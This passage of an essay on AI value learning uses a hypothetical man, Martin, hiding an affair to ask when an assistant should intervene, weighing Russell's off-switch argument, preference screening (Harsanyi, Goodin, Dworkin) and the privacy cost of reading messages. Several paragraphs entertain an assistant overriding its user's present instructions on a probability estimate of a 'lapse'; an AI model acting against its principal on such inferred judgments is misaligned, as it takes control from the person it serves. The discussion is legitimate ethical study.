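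The assistant could also leave him alone. Suppose this has a loss of 0.3 whichever reading is correct. Leaving him alone is then better than acting on the best guess, and the assistant should step in only if it is more than 70% sure of a lapse. Martin's "yes" in the table would raise the chance of a lapse to only 66%. A private payment to prevent meetings, which raised it to 89% in the earlier calculation, would be enough. Staying uncertain protects Martin from interference based on weak evidence, but it also leaves him without help if he is failing and never provides stronger evidence.

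The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, argues that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to let them switch it off, since they would do so only if it was doing something wrong. This reasoning works less well when the person switching it off is giving in to temptation. If Martin asks for help on Sunday and overrides the assistant on Tuesday evening, the override could be a correction or part of a lapse.

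Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one that maximises engagement. Martin could similarly decide on Sunday how the assistant should treat Tuesday's instructions. But people may not know what will serve them best. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an AI should act on their choices or their instructions, and when one of these worked better, participants didn't choose it reliably more often than chance. Schelling's example of Captain Ahab also suggests that what Martin decides when he is calmer may not always be what the assistant should follow.

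### The official who needs school fees

Russell also describes a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine that learned from this official wouldn't have to start stealing. It could understand why he takes the money and help him send his children to school.

The assistant doesn't need to know whether the official secretly rejects honesty or values it and keeps failing. Either way, he wants his children to go to school. The assistant can help with that by finding them a scholarship, without helping him take bribes.

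This works only if the bribe is a means to something else. If the official stops taking bribes once his children have scholarships, he probably did want the money for school fees. If he carries on and buys a sports car, he wanted something more. Martin may be seeing his colleague because he is lonely in the evenings, in which case he might be just as happy joining a choir or spending more time with his wife. But if he is in love with his colleague, neither would be a substitute.

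The learner therefore has to infer a person's ends from his conduct, which again requires assumptions. But a mistake here may do less harm. If the assistant suggests a choir and Martin isn't interested, he loses little. If it books a hotel for him when he is trying to stop, he could lose his marriage.

### Preferences that harm other people

A learner that discovers what someone wants doesn't have to help him get it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *help understanding preferences and evil* complains that Russell makes it sound as if learning people's preferences solves the problem of AI learning things we consider bad, when it doesn't. Part of Russell's answer in his talk is that the machine should respect everybody's preferences, not only its user's. Martin's wife doesn't want him to deceive her, so the assistant would have to consider her preference even if it were certain he preferred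 the affair.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism based on people's preferences, but gave no weight to those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. *Laundering Preferences* (1986), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, also defends screening out some preferences before society acts on them.

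Harsanyi's rule probably wouldn't exclude Martin's desire for his colleague, because he isn't having the affair to hurt his wife. The assistant would still have to weigh his desire against the harm to her. If he were having the affair to humiliate her, Harsanyi would give his desire to humiliate her no weight. Similarly, a tax evader's wish for more money would count, but so would the interests of everyone who pays for the roads he uses.

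These exclusions could bring back the public norms that led people to hide. If the assistant counted the congregation's disapproval as a harm, it might stop Martin from doing something that hurt nobody. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a way to limit this. He distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do, and objected to letting external preferences decide what others may do. If we follow him, the congregation's wish that Martin be faithful would not count against the affair, but his wife's wish not to be deceived in her own marriage would.

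Edelman and colleagues argue that people who correct or exclude preferences rely on moral judgements from outside those preferences. That is a reason for designers to state the judgements openly. An assistant can refuse to write Martin's lies to his wife because they would wrong her, without claiming that he secretly wants to be faithful. It could refuse on either reading, so this part of its decision doesn't depend on the 56%.

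### The cost of looking

A value learner can learn from hidden conduct only if someone collects records of it. The second phone holds messages from Martin's colleague as well as his own, and perhaps his wife's medical news or a friend's confession. None of these people agreed to let an assistant study them. A company that read everyone's messages to find affairs would also be reading the messages of people who weren't having one.

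In the example with equal costs, knowing for certain whether the affair was a lapse would be worth at most 0.44 units to Martin. Suppose a leak of his messages would do him 20 units of harm, because he could lose his job and friends as well as his marriage. If collecting the messages raised the chance of a leak by more than 2.2 percentage points, the expected harm to Martin would exceed any benefit from settling the question, even before counting the harm to other people.

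Watching people also changes what they do. If Martin knew that the assistant read his second phone, he might buy a third. His messages on the second would then be as guarded as his public conduct. Someone who wasn't having an affair might stop confiding in friends about an attraction he never meant to act on, and lose some of the reticence that Nagel defends.

The assistant could learn something useful with much less intrusion by offering every user a private way to block a contact for a set time and keeping any record of this on the phone. It wouldn't have to read messages or know why someone wanted the block. If Martin blocks his colleague every Sunday and tries to remove the block every Tuesday evening, he is probably struggling to keep away from her, though he may only be afraid that his wife will find out.
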